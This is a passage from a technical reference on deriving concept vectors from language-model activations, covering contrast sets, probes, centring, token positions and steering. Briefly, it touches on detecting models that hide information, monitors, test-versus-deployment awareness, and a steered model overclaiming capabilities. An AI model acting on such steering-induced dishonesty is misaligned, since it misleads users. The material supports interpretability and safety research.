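with a positive score meaning that h lies closer to the refused harmful requests. At the last token of the request, the harmful requests that the model went on to accept mostly scored positive and the harmless ones it went on to refuse mostly scored negative. The activations were grouped by harm. After the template's markers the pattern reversed, and the activations were grouped by refusal, although in Llama 2 this happened only in the later layers.

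Both averages came from the same labelled requests each time. When harm and refusal coincide in the labels, the recording position determines which one the resulting vector mostly represents.

Zhao and colleagues then computed separate vectors for harmfulness and refusal. For harmfulness, they subtracted the mean for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones at the end of the request. For refusal, they subtracted the mean for accepted requests from the mean for refused ones at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the average cosine between the two vectors was about 0.1. By comparison, held-out refused requests had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal vector, and accepted ones had an average of −0.14.

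The low figure overstates the effect of the labels, because the two vectors differ in position as well as in label. Computing both vectors at the same position would show how much of the gap comes from the labels.

A steering experiment gives better evidence that the targets differ. Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also a word typical of refusals. Adding the harmfulness vector moved the model's answers towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal vector generally left them at "No". If both vectors represented the same thing, they should have moved the answers in the same direction.

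The separation is cleaner in some models than in others. Another test classified requests by a harmfulness score averaged over all layers, with zero as the cut-off. The table gives the share of mistakes that this score correctly classified as harmful or harmless.

| Model | Harmful but accepted | Harmless but refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 93.9% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 59.3% | 78.5% |
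| Qwen2-Instruct-7B | 54.6% | 91.6% |

In Llama 3 and Qwen2, over 40% of the harmful requests that the model accepted scored as harmless on this measure. The model may have misclassified these requests, or, as Zhao and colleagues suspect, zero may be the wrong cut-off. They also find that the harmfulness vector changes with the type of risk, whereas refusal vectors for different risks are more alike. A stimulus set that covers only one type of harm is therefore likely to give a vector specific to that type.

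### Responses scored by a judge

Refusals are formulaic, so researchers can detect them by searching for stock phrases. This doesn't work for flattery or malice, so they often have a second language model, called a judge, score the responses.

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) combine such scores with labels assigned by instruction. They write one instruction that elicits a character trait and another that suppresses it, and have the model answer the same questions under both. The judge scores each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. Responses to the eliciting instruction stay in the positive set only if they score above 50, and responses to the suppressing instruction stay in the negative set only if they score below 50. The concept vector is the difference in means between the two sets.

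The filter removes responses in which the model ignored its instruction. Suppose that the instruction adds or subtracts a vector i and that showing the trait adds or subtracts a vector r. If a fraction f of the responses to the eliciting instruction show the trait, and none of the responses to the suppressing one do, the difference in means without a filter is

μ+ − μ− = 2i + 2f·r

If a model complies only 60% of the time, the part that represents its behaviour would shrink by 40%. With a perfect judge, the filter raises f to 1 and restores that part in full.

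The instruction's contribution, 2i, remains. To remove it, a researcher would need responses that show the trait without the instruction or lack it despite the instruction, and the filter discards these. Labelling all responses by the judge's score alone would keep them. But if the model nearly always follows the instruction, there will be few such responses, and the effects of instruction and behaviour will still be hard to separate.

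Filtering can also upset the balance of topics. If the model rarely gives a malicious answer to a question about cooking, even when told to, cooking will disappear from the positive set and stay in the negative one. Dropping both answers to a question whenever either fails the test avoids this. If the judge scores blunt answers as malicious, the vector will also partly represent bluntness.

### Graded labels

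A cut-off at 50 gives scores of 51 and 95 the same label, whereas graded labels keep the difference between them. Some data already has graded labels, such as customers' ratings from 1 to 5. A ranking can also help in choosing pairs. Zou and colleagues derived vectors that represent power from a dataset that ranks scenarios by how much power they involve, and found that pairs further apart in the ranking gave vectors that generalised better.

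Davarmanesh and colleagues derive graded labels from the model's internals. Binary labels assign 1 to every prompt with a concept prefix and 0 to every other prompt, but they object that a prefix does not affect all prompts equally. A prefix that asks for someone who is afraid of snakes will strongly affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" but perhaps not the answer to "What color is the sky?"

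They measure the strength of the effect by attention. At each layer, a token's attention consists of weights that add up to 1 and determine how much information the token takes from each position so far. The label of a prompt p with a prefix at layer ℓ is the total weight on the prefix:

y(p, ℓ) = Σⱼ A(ℓ)[k, j]

The sum runs over the tokens j of the prefix. The activation is recorded at token k, which the method selects separately for each layer, so the same prompt can have different labels at different layers. If 30% of token k's attention falls on the prefix, the label is 0.3. Prompts without a prefix keep the label 0.

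Replacing binary labels with graded ones changes the vector, as a simplified calculation shows. With a strong penalty on large coefficients, linear regression weights each activation by its label minus the average label. For two prompts with a prefix and two without, binary labels of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give weights of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so the vector is the difference in means. Graded labels of 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0 give weights of 0.35, −0.05, −0.15 and −0.15. The vector then depends mainly on the first prompt, and the second counts slightly as a counterexample although it has the prefix.

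Davarmanesh and colleagues tested the vectors by using them to steer a model. For each of 512 concepts, they asked the steered model five questions and had GPT-4o decide whether each answer showed the concept. The table gives the average success rates. RFM (recursive feature machine) is a non-linear method that a later section explains.

| Model and method | Prompts per concept | Binary labels | Graded labels |
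|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, linear regression | 400 | 50.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RFM | 400 | 78.2% | 94.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, RFM | 400 | 74.7% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, RFM | 1,200 | 72.1% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, RFM | 400 | 83.0% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, RFM | 1,200 | 83.4% | 84.3% |

Graded labels produced a large gain in the 8B model, mostly where binary labels did badly. With RFM, success rose from 62.7% to 93.6% for personas but fell from 99.0% to 96.9% for moods. Results for the larger models are mixed. In Llama-3.1-70B, graded labels did worse than binary labels with 400 prompts and only slightly better with 1,200.

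The comparison also favoured graded labels because it took each question's best result over several steering strengths, and usually tried more strengths for the graded vectors. When Davarmanesh and colleagues repeated the test on the 8B model with the same strengths for both, graded labels still did better. They do not report such a check for the 70B models.

Attention to the prefix is only a proxy for the concept. A token may attend strongly to the prefix only because the prefix contains an instruction to play a role, and its label would be just as high. The steering results suggest that the proxy is often good, at least for concepts that a prefix can evoke.

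### Finding a direction without labels

A researcher can also leave the stimuli unlabelled and look for structure in their activations. Zou and colleagues do this by pairing stimuli at random, taking the difference between the activations in each pair, and using principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most. To see when this works, suppose that each activation contains +c or −c for the concept and +g or −g for an unrelated property such as topic, that c and g are perpendicular, and that all combinations are equally common. The two stimuli in a random pair then differ in the concept half of the time, and likewise in the topic, so the variance of the differences is 2|c|² along c and 2|g|² along g. The method therefore finds the concept direction if c is longer than g, and the topic direction if g is longer.

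The prompt can influence which concept the method finds, even when the stimuli have no labels. Zou and colleagues applied the method to everyday scenarios that varied in pleasantness, with a prompt asking the model to consider the happiness in each. One direction accounted for far more of the variation than any other, and it separated the pleasant scenarios from the unpleasant ones. Leaving out the request greatly reduced the accuracy.

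Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, use logic instead. They turn each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no, of which exactly one is true. They subtract the average activation of all the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and do the same for the "no" statements, so that a probe cannot simply read off the answer word. Then they train a probe that assigns probabilities p and q to the two statements by minimising

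(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term requires the probabilities to add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy this requirement, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. With both terms, that probe has a loss of 0.25 per question, compared with 0.01 for a probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1.

A probe that gives 0.1 and 0.9 has the same loss, 0.01, as one that gives 0.9 and 0.1, so the method does not distinguish truth from falsehood. The probe's sign is arbitrary, like that of a principal component, and a few labels are enough to fix it. If a vector sorts statements correctly 80% of the time, a majority vote over five labelled statements gives the right sign about 94% of the time.

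Zou and colleagues compared the two approaches on six language tasks using the DeBERTa model. Their own method averaged 82% accuracy and the consistency method 69%, with gaps ranging from 2 to 29 points across tasks. They took the 69% figure from the earlier publication but ran their own method with their own prompts, which name the property in question, so the gap does not come from the formulas alone.

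Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection to both methods in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. They prove that a probe can satisfy the consistency condition perfectly without tracking truth. For example, a probe would have zero loss if it gave the "yes" statement 1 and the "no" statement 0 for questions about animals, and did the reverse for all other questions. Many probes are consistent, and which one training finds depends on which property stands out most in the activations.

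They tested this by adding one of two irrelevant words at random to each prompt, and the methods that used no labels tended to find the word instead of the answer. When they added a character's opinion to the prompts, the methods could find that instead. Labels for truth would have exposed both errors, since neither the random word nor the opinion reliably matches those labels.

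## What positive, negative and neutral sets contribute to the vector

A difference in means compares two sets, so positive, negative and neutral stimuli give three possible differences. These generally point in different directions, even if every label is correct. A vector for joy, for example, depends on whether the researcher subtracts the average for stories of grief or for assembly instructions.

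### What cancels and what remains

Suppose that each activation is a sum of three parts:

h = b + c + g

The common part b is the same for every text in the study and includes, for example, the effect of a shared template. The part c comes from the concept, and g comes from everything else that varies between texts, such as topic, length and style. Averaging over each set gives μ+ = b + c+ + g+ for the positive texts, μ− = b + c− + g− for the negative ones and μ0 = b + c0 + g0 for the neutral ones. The three differences are then

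μ+ − μ− = (c+ − c−) + (g+ − g−)

μ+ − μ0 = (c+ − c0) + (g+ − g0)

μ− − μ0 = (c− − c0) + (g− − g0)

The common part cancels in every subtraction. If neutral texts do not evoke the concept, c0 is zero, so μ+ − μ0 keeps all of c+, whereas μ+ − μ− keeps only the difference between the two poles. The remaining parts cancel only if the two sets have the same average topic, length and style. This is nearly true of two stories written from the same setup, but not of a story and an assembly manual.

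Comparing story formats checks the assumption that the parts add up. If a heading in front of every story added the same vector to every activation, that vector would belong to b and cancel, and the concept vector would be identical with and without the heading. Scherbakov and colleagues found the two concept vectors close but not identical, so the sum is a good approximation.

### Two poles measured from neutral

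In this example, joy is the concept, grief is its opposite, and assembly instructions are the neutral text. Each activation has three made-up numbers, which represent pleasantness, emotional intensity and a part that all texts share.

| Set | Pleasantness | Intensity | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joyful stories (μ+) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Stories of grief (μ−) | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Assembly instructions (μ0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

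Joy minus grief is (5, 0, 0), joy minus neutral is (3, 2, 0) and grief minus neutral is (−2, 2, 0). The first two vectors have a cosine of 0.83, an angle of 34 degrees. They differ because subtracting grief removes intensity, the second coordinate, since joy and grief stories are equally intense, while subtracting the neutral average keeps it.

One might expect joy and grief, measured from neutral, to point in opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. Their cosine is only −0.20, so they are closer to perpendicular than to opposite. To see why, let d be the difference between the poles, μ+ − μ−, and let m be the step from the neutral average to the midpoint between the poles. Joy minus neutral is then m + d/2 and grief minus neutral is m − d/2, and their dot product is

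(m + d/2) · (m − d/2) = |m|² − |d|²/4

In the example, m is (0.5, 2, 0) and the dot product is 4.25 − 6.25 = −2. m gets longer as the two poles share more features that neutral text lacks. If both poles had an intensity of 3 instead of 2, the cosine would be +0.20, and joy and grief would look mildly similar. Joy and grief are exact opposites only if the neutral average lies on the straight line between their averages.

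This may help explain why the directions for "is true" and "is false" in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* were not exact opposites. True and false statements may share a property that other text lacks, such as making a claim the model can check.

Two traits that seem opposed can also both increase relative to neutral in a model's behaviour. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, told three language models to answer in one of twelve styles, and had a judge model compare each answer with one written without a style instruction. Asking for efficient or detailed answers had opposing effects on most of the ratings. Yet when the instruction was to be helpful, the judge found the answers more efficient than the neutral ones in 59.0% of comparisons and more detailed in 62.9%. These are ratings of text, so they do not establish how the models' activations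 are arranged.

Whether intensity belongs to the concept depends on how the researcher defines the concept. If joy includes being moved, joy minus grief leaves out part of it. Joy minus neutral includes intensity, which is irrelevant if the researcher only wants to know whether a feeling is pleasant. Without a neutral set, the researcher can't tell how much the two poles share, because joy minus grief is (5, 0, 0) whether their common intensity is 0 or 100.

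### Two meanings of "negative" and of "neutral"

Papers use "negative" both for texts that express the opposite of a concept and for texts that merely lack it. EasySteer, a software framework for steering (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), allows negative samples to be either opposite to the target concept or independent of it. In AxBench, a collection of concepts for testing steering methods, all concepts share one negative set of texts that lack the concept. Wehner and colleagues would call such texts neutral and reserve "negative" for counterexamples. Vectors that two papers describe as a positive mean minus a negative mean can therefore differ in what they measure.

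A negative set can also mix the two kinds. If a fraction p of it consists of opposites and the rest is neutral, the difference in means is

p(μ+ − μ−) + (1 − p)(μ+ − μ0)

If the comparison set is half grief and half assembly instructions, the vector for joy is (4, 1, 0). Changing the proportions can turn the vector to any direction between the one given by grief alone and the one given by assembly instructions alone, so a study that puts "everything that isn't joyful" in one set should report what the set contains.

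For some concepts, the choice between a negative and a neutral set matters little or doesn't arise. A non-toxic message is mainly a message without toxicity, so the opposite of toxicity is nearly the same as its absence. Bread has no natural opposite, so the only possible contrast is with other things.

"Neutral" is ambiguous as well. It can describe a text unrelated to the concept, which is how this reference uses the word, or a text that deals with the concept's subject without taking sides. A bittersweet farewell is emotional but about equally pleasant and unpleasant, so its activation in the example might be (0, 2, 1). Subtracting that from the activations for joy and grief gives (3, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0), which point in opposite directions. The intensity cancels, as it does in joy minus grief. Researchers who want the effect of a neutral baseline therefore have to choose texts unrelated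 to the concept, but they can use balanced texts to isolate the difference between the poles.

### The choice of antagonist

A researcher who contrasts a concept with an opposite has to choose which opposite to use. Scherbakov and colleagues argue that a label such as "honesty" doesn't determine a direction by itself, because contrasting the concept with different opposites can produce different features. They therefore treat the pair of concept and opposite as the basic unit.

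Suppose one entry of the activation tracks whether a character's statements are true, and another tracks how much the character reveals. Honest characters average (2, 1). Liars talk just as much but say false things, so they average (−2, 1). Secretive characters say little, and what they say is mostly true, so they average (1, −2).

| Antagonist | Honesty vector |
|---|---|
| Lying | (4, 0) |
| Secrecy | (1, 3) |

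Both vectors use the same honest stories and could reasonably be called an "honesty vector", but their cosine is only 0.32, an angle of about 72 degrees. They would also score the same text differently. The vector from the contrast with lying gives a secretive character a score of 4, halfway between the neutral score of 0 and an honest character's 8. The vector from the contrast with secrecy gives the secretive character −5 and the honest one 5. The vector from lying would therefore be a poor choice for detecting a model that hides information.

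If one antagonist gives the vector μ+ − μA and another gives μ+ − μB, the concept's own average, μ+, cancels and the vectors differ by μB − μA. How far the vector turns depends on how far apart the antagonists are, compared with their distance from the concept. Choosing between near-synonyms such as "lying" and "deceiving" as the antagonist will hardly change the vector.

Because the vector is a difference in means, the pair defines its direction. The model may still have a representation of honesty apart from its opposites. The vectors (4, 0) and (1, 3) could both reflect a single stored direction plus the peculiarities of each antagonist. Researchers could test this by contrasting honesty with many antagonists and checking whether the resulting vectors share a large component. A shared component would still include anything peculiar to the honest stories, such as their length, because the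 same stories enter every subtraction.

A close antagonist makes the contrast more specific but harder to measure, because the subtraction removes more of the concept part and leaves the random variation between texts. In the story corpus, vectors took more stories to stabilize when the two poles used similar words. Truthfulness against lying and loyalty against betrayal were among the slowest 5% of all 1,036 pairs.

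### Unrelated texts as the contrast class

Neutral texts can take the place of the negative set. Kim and colleagues did this for images when they contrasted striped things with random photos. A random collection may contain a few striped things too. If it does so in a fraction q of cases, the average difference becomes

μ+ − μ_random = (1 − q)(μ+ − μ_rest)

where μ_rest is the average of the random photos without stripes. The vector gets shorter, but its direction stays the same, provided that the striped things in the random set resemble those in the positive set. This makes random counterexamples forgiving and cheap, since one collection serves every concept.

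*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applies the idea to words. It studies whether a language model can notice when researchers add a concept vector to its activations, and it needs vectors for 500 concepts, including bread, justice and orchids. For each word w, the vector is

v_w = h_w − (1/100) Σ h_n

Here h_w is the activation at the last token of the prompt "Tell me about w", and the sum runs over the activations for 100 common nouns unrelated to the 500 test words. Every prompt uses the same request and chat template, so their contributions cancel, at least approximately. Each concept is represented by a single prompt, so anything odd about how the model processes that prompt stays in the vector.

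The vectors carry information about the words they represent. The experimenters added them to the activations of Gemma3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. When the model reported one, it named the right concept 47% of the time for concepts it rarely detected and 66% of the time for those it detected in at least nine out of ten trials. Random guessing among hundreds of words would almost never succeed.

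Subtracting ordinary nouns probably leaves more than the individual concept in each of these vectors. The average cosine between two of them was 0.03, but the standard deviation was 0.28, so many pairs were far from perpendicular. A single direction accounted for 18% of the variation among the vectors. Prompts about concrete objects, science and code lay towards one end of a nearly parallel direction, and prompts about abstract concepts lay towards the other. The vector for "justice" therefore probably contains some general abstractness, which other abstract nouns would share. Using words such as "freedom" and "tradition" as the baseline would remove more of this, but each kind of concept would then need its own baseline.

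### Centring on an average

A set's mean is a poor concept vector because it includes the common part b, which can be much larger than the part related to the concept. Centring removes b by subtracting an average over a broad collection of texts. The collection need not be strictly neutral if it covers enough different subjects that no single concept dominates its average. Jorgensen and colleagues proposed mean-centring in 2023 as an improvement to steering.

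When a study covers many concepts, their own texts can supply the average. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, take the mean of all K class means,

μ_G = (1/K) Σ μ_k

and measure each concept from there. Averaging the class means gives every concept the same weight, however many texts it has. The sum includes the target concept t itself, but this makes no difference to the direction:

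μ_t − μ_G = (1 − 1/K)(μ_t − μ_others)

where μ_others is the mean of the remaining classes. Centring on all concepts and contrasting one concept with the rest are the same method up to a factor.

With only two classes, the formula gives half of μ+ − μ−. Centring truthful and untruthful answers on their joint mean therefore gives a vector in the same direction as μ+ − μ−, and the two are identical once scaled to length 1. Centring can change the direction only if the average includes data besides these two sets.

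AxBench has many concepts and a concept-free set, so researchers can use it to compare a neutral baseline with the mean of all classes. Xenos and colleagues steered three models with both kinds of vector and gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for showing the concept, following the request and being fluent. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. Vectors centred on the mean of all classes scored higher in all three models. For Gemma-2-9B, the plain difference from the neutral set scored 0.48, and the reported figures imply a score of about 0.66 for centring alone. Their full method, which adds a filter explained in a later section, scored 0.84.

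The gain probably arises because texts written to contain a concept, whatever it is, share something that concept-free texts lack. Subtracting the concept-free average leaves this shared part in every vector, just as subtracting the average for assembly instructions leaves emotional intensity in the vectors for both joy and grief. Subtracting the average over many concepts removes most of it. AxBench does not pair its concepts with opposites, so the comparison does not show how a neutral baseline differs from an opposite one.

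A few other concepts seem to be enough. Xenos and colleagues started with only the target and the concept-free set, then added randomly chosen concepts. Adding five to ten brought most of the improvement. The score was 0.811 with ten, peaked at 0.814 with twenty, and fell somewhat with fifty. The added concepts also entered the filter, so centring may account for only part of this pattern.

Centring makes each emotion's vector depend on which other emotions are in the list. Sofroniew and colleagues computed each emotion's vector relative to the mean of all the others, and Scherbakov and colleagues object that most emotions in such a list are unpleasant. A vector for calm would then mostly represent pleasantness in general rather than the contrast with anxiety, and changing the list would change what it represents.

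Two numbers per emotion, for pleasantness and tension, are enough to illustrate the objection. Let calm be (2, −2).

| Calm measured from | Average of the contrast | Vector for calm |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, grief and shame | (−3, 0) | (5, −2) |
| Excitement, joy and pride | (3, 2) | (−1, −4) |
| Anxiety | (−1, 3) | (3, −5) |

The vector for calm points mainly toward pleasantness when calm is contrasted with unpleasant emotions, but mainly toward relaxation, and even slightly toward unpleasantness, when it is contrasted with pleasant ones. The cosine between the two vectors is only 0.14. Naming anxiety as the antagonist makes the contrast explicit and keeps it fixed when the list of emotions changes.

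The objection is sound, but it applies more to which emotions are averaged than to centring itself. A list with equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant emotions would avoid the tilt. A named opposite doesn't isolate a single quality either, since the contrast with anxiety in the table still mixes relaxation with pleasantness. The average over all other emotions is the more relevant contrast for a researcher who wants to tell calm from every other emotion.

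### Removing the directions in which neutral texts vary

The uses described so far need only the neutral texts' average. Their variation is useful too. Neutral texts differ from each other in length, style and many other ways that have nothing to do with the concept, and a concept vector may have picked up some of these differences by accident. The remedy is to run the model on neutral texts, find the few directions along which their activations vary most, and remove those directions from the concept vector:

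v′ = v − Σ (v · u_i) u_i

The vectors u_i are the directions found, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. Suppose the third entry of an activation now stands for text length, and the joyful stories happened to be long, so the vector for joy is (3, 2, 4). If neutral texts vary mainly in length, u is (0, 0, 1), and the formula turns the vector into (3, 2, 0).

Sofroniew and colleagues projected out neutral components in this way for their emotion vectors. Scherbakov and colleagues accept that this helps but note that it does not remove every unwanted difference. The projection removes only the directions in which the neutral texts vary strongly. If all the neutral texts were news reports, for example, a difference between diaries and fables could remain in the vector.

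Emotional intensity would also survive, because emotionally neutral texts hardly vary in it and so it will not be among the directions u_i. Subtracting the mean over all emotions removes the intensity they share, since that mean contains it. The two steps therefore complement each other, and it makes sense to use both.

Projecting out the directions in which the neutral set varies most can damage the vector if the texts are less neutral than they look. If the set includes complaints and thank-you notes, pleasantness may be one of those directions. Removing it would turn (3, 2, 0) into (0, 2, 0), which lacks the component that distinguishes joy from grief. Researchers can check for this by comparing the vector's length before and after the projection and testing whether the projected vector still separates the positive from the negative texts.

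### Neutral texts as a third class

A two-class probe has to assign every text to one of its classes, even when neither label applies. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* therefore uses probes with three classes: true, false and neither.

In the example of joy and grief, a simple two-way classifier puts its boundary halfway between the two averages, at a pleasantness of 0.5. It therefore labels a cheerful set of assembly instructions with the activation (0.8, 0, 1) as joyful. A three-way classifier that picks the nearest average labels the same instructions as neutral, because their squared distance is 0.64 to the neutral average, 8.84 to the joyful one and 11.84 to the grieving one.

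A common form of three-class probe has one weight vector per class, w+, w− and w0. It takes the dot product of each with the activation and converts the three results into probabilities with a softmax. Adding the same vector to all three weight vectors shifts every result by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Only the differences between weight vectors matter, and two of them, w+ − w0 and w− − w0, determine the third, w+ − w−. A three-class probe therefore yields two independent vectors, compared with one for a two-class probe, and the concept operator becomes a small matrix. The researcher can compare the positive and negative classes with each other, or each with neutral, without assuming that positive and negative are opposites.

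The neutral class needs varied texts. If its only examples are assembly instructions, a probe may learn to recognise manuals and then classify a neutral poem or question as positive or negative.

### Which contrast suits detection

One can compare the contrasts as detectors by scoring the same texts with both joy vectors. An astonished text is intense but neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

| Text | Activation | Joy minus grief (5, 0, 0) | Joy minus neutral (3, 2, 0) |
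|---|---|---|---|
| Joyful | (3, 2, 1) | 15 | 13 |
| Astonished | (0, 2, 1) | 0 | 4 |
| Neutral | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Grieving | (−2, 2, 1) | −10 | −2 |

Joy minus grief separates the poles by 25 points, compared with 15 for joy minus neutral. It is the better choice if every text is known to be one or the other, as with statements that must be true or false, or if confusing the poles would be the worst error. But it gives astonished and neutral texts the same score, so its score doesn't indicate whether a text is emotional.

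A monitor for ordinary conversations has a different task, because it must distinguish the concept from text that is mostly unrelated to it. The joy-minus-neutral vector is built from this comparison. However, other emotional texts also score above neutral, so the vector may cause false alarms on astonished texts. Adding astonished texts to the contrast class would help, as would scoring each text with both vectors and accepting it only if both scores are high.

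A researcher who prefers the contrast between opposites still needs neutral texts to set the threshold, because the positive and negative sets don't determine where unrelated text falls between them. If assembly instructions had a pleasantness of 2 instead of 0, they would score 10 with the vector (5, 0, 0), well above the midpoint of 2.5 between the joy and grief scores. A detector with its threshold at that midpoint would separate joy from grief perfectly but would also classify the instructions as joyful.

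The zero point is unreliable for another reason. The common part b cancels when one computes the vector, but it is still present in every new activation. The score of a new text therefore includes v · b, and a score above zero need not indicate the concept. Scherbakov and colleagues allow for this when they compare many concepts at once by taking the cosine between an activation and each concept vector, subtracting the average cosine over a reference set, and dividing by the standard deviation over that set.

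If the reference texts' cosines for one concept average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a cosine of 0.12 is one standard deviation above average. For another concept with an average of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a cosine of 0.05 is two standard deviations above average, so the lower cosine is more unusual. The reference set can be neutral texts or ordinary texts of the kind the detector will process, depending on what should count as normal.

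### Which contrast suits changing a concept's intensity

Adding a vector to an activation shifts it, so the right sets to contrast depend on what the text is like before the shift and what it should be like afterwards.

| Change | With joy minus grief | With joy minus neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Add to neutral text (0, 0, 1) | (5, 0, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| Add to grieving text (−2, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) | (1, 4, 1) |
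| Subtract from joyful text (3, 2, 1) | (−2, 2, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

Adding the joy-minus-grief vector turns grief into exactly joy, and subtracting it turns joy into grief. Adding the joy-minus-neutral vector makes neutral text joyful, and subtracting it makes joyful text neutral. Each vector does badly at the other's task. Adding joy minus grief to neutral text makes it very pleasant without any intensity, a combination found in none of the three sets. Changing the strength doesn't fix this, because the vector has no intensity component. Adding joy minus neutral to grief produces something mildly pleasant and twice as intense as either joy or grief.

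The right contrast for making a model less flattering depends on what should replace the flattery. Subtracting a vector that contrasts flattery with harshness can make the model harsh, while subtracting one that contrasts it with neutral examples is more likely to leave a plain answer. This arithmetic describes only the layer where the vector is subtracted, and later layers may respond in ways it does not predict.

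Scherbakov and colleagues give an example using a vector that contrasts intellectual honesty about limits with its antagonist, overclaiming. A user asks Qwen3-8B why it is the better language model. Adding the vector led the model to offer information about its capabilities and limitations. Subtracting it led the model to call itself "the ultimate genius" and claim to have won the most prestigious awards. With a different antagonist, subtraction might well have produced a different kind of dishonesty. One example cannot establish how often subtracting a vector produces the antagonist.

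Im and Li, cited by Wehner and colleagues, show that the difference in means is the optimal vector for moving negative examples onto positive ones. Applying it to examples that are already positive causes large losses in performance. In the example, adding joy minus grief to a joyful text gives (8, 2, 1), which is far more pleasant than any joyful story in the set. This is a reason to measure how much of the concept a text already has before steering.

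A vector computed against a neutral baseline can change traits other than the intended one. Cho and colleagues computed style vectors by subtracting the activations for ordinary responses from those for responses in a given style, and used them to repair the side effects of prompting for a style. When they told Llama-3-8B to be concise, a judge preferred its answers to neutral ones for conciseness in 81% of comparisons, but for expertise in only 28%. Adding the expertise vector raised expertise to 66% but cut conciseness to 37%.

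Asking for expertise makes answers longer, typically in more than 70% of comparisons with neutral ones. The difference between expert and neutral responses therefore probably includes a component for length, which works against the instruction to be concise. Contrasting expert answers with amateur answers of the same length would exclude that component, but it might not solve the whole problem. When Cho and colleagues used no vector and asked for answers that were both concise and expert, conciseness still fell to 48%. Part of the conflict seems to come from how the model expresses expertise, and changing the baseline would not remove that part.

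## Choosing the layer, component and token position

A label applies to a whole text, but each activation belongs to one token at one layer. A researcher who keeps every activation from a story about a liar labels those from "the" and "kitchen" as "dishonest", along with those from the lie itself. The concept vector therefore depends on which activations the researcher keeps from each text.

### What can have reached each token

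Attention runs from left to right, so an activation can reflect only its own token and the tokens before it.

| Position | What the activation can reflect |
|---|---|
| The word that names the concept | The prompt up to and including that word |
| Last token of the prompt | The whole prompt, but none of the reply |
| Answer letter | The question, both options and the chosen letter |
| Each token of the reply | The prompt and the reply so far |
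| Average over a text | A mixture, since early tokens reflect little of the text and late ones nearly all of it |

Some token positions cannot work. The "amount of concept" template names the concept, such as "happiness", both before and after the scenario. At the first mention, the model has not yet processed the scenario, so the activation is the same for every scenario and the difference in means is zero. The activation at the second mention can reflect the scenario. Zou and colleagues found that, for judging how pleasant a scenario is, the concept word worked well in the middle layers and the last token worked well in both middle and later layers. They use the last token by default. If the model splits a concept word such as "truthfulness" into several tokens, they suggest using the most representative token or averaging over all of them.

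In a two-option question, the two prompts of a pair are identical until the answer letter, so their activations do not differ at any earlier position. Later positions can work, and *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), which looks for a direction that separates tests from real use, records the activation at the closing parenthesis after the chosen letter. Taking a fixed position in every text had often picked up an end-of-text marker or padding (filler tokens that make all texts in a batch the same length). This mistake is easy to overlook because the formula returns a vector for padding too.

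### One token or an average over many

A single token can be a poor summary of a text. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) computed vectors for languages and got better results by averaging over all tokens than by using only the last one. Its explanation is that information about the language is spread over the whole text, while the last token is often punctuation. A full stop, for example, is the same in Spanish and German, so it doesn't show which language the text is in.

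Averaging works less well when only a few tokens show the concept. If a lie adds the vector c to 5 tokens out of 100, the average contains only 0.05c. Max pooling avoids this dilution by taking the largest value of each entry over all tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared averaging, max pooling and using only the last token for detecting environmental, social and governance themes. The last token worked best for environmental themes, and max pooling worked best for social and governance themes.

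Max pooling is sensitive to outliers, as the same study notes. It also takes the largest value of each activation entry separately, so its result depends on the coordinate system, even though one could rotate the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour. An average avoids this problem because it rotates along with the stream. A researcher interested in short passages can instead compute the vector from averages and then look for the highest-scoring tokens in a new text. Scherbakov and colleagues search real conversations in roughly this way, ranking them by the top quarter of their token scores.

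To compute the vectors, they average over each story except its first 50 tokens. The two stories in a pair start from the same situation, so the opening probably carries little information about which pole a story belongs to.

They also measured what a token's score on the concept vector reflects at each layer of Qwen3-8B. Near the first layer, the score had a correlation of 0.36 with whether the word itself was typical of one pole, but this fell to 0.075 by the output. The score's correlation with the preceding words reached 0.44 at layer 22 of 36. At that layer, the score also had a correlation of 0.14 with later words. The model cannot attend to later tokens, so this probably reflects its predictions about how the story continues.

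From layer 7 onwards, punctuation separated the two poles more clearly than any other kind of token. At layer 22 the signal-to-noise ratio was 2.16 for punctuation, 1.90 for function words such as "the" and 1.64 for content words. A comma means almost nothing by itself, but the model seems to gather information about the preceding text there. Punctuation can therefore be a good position for finding a concept such as honesty, even though it can be a poor one for finding a language.

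An average of activations also encodes the words themselves. If the honest stories mention dinner more often, the vector will partly represent "dinner". To reduce this effect, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) matches each activation from the positive texts with the most similar one from the negative texts and subtracts the match. When both come from the word "dinner", the word's contribution cancels and the difference in context remains. The method is useful for texts that do not form close pairs. However, the most similar negative activation may come from a passage where the liar tells the truth, and subtracting it then removes some of the concept as well.

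### Four tokens at the end of a prompt

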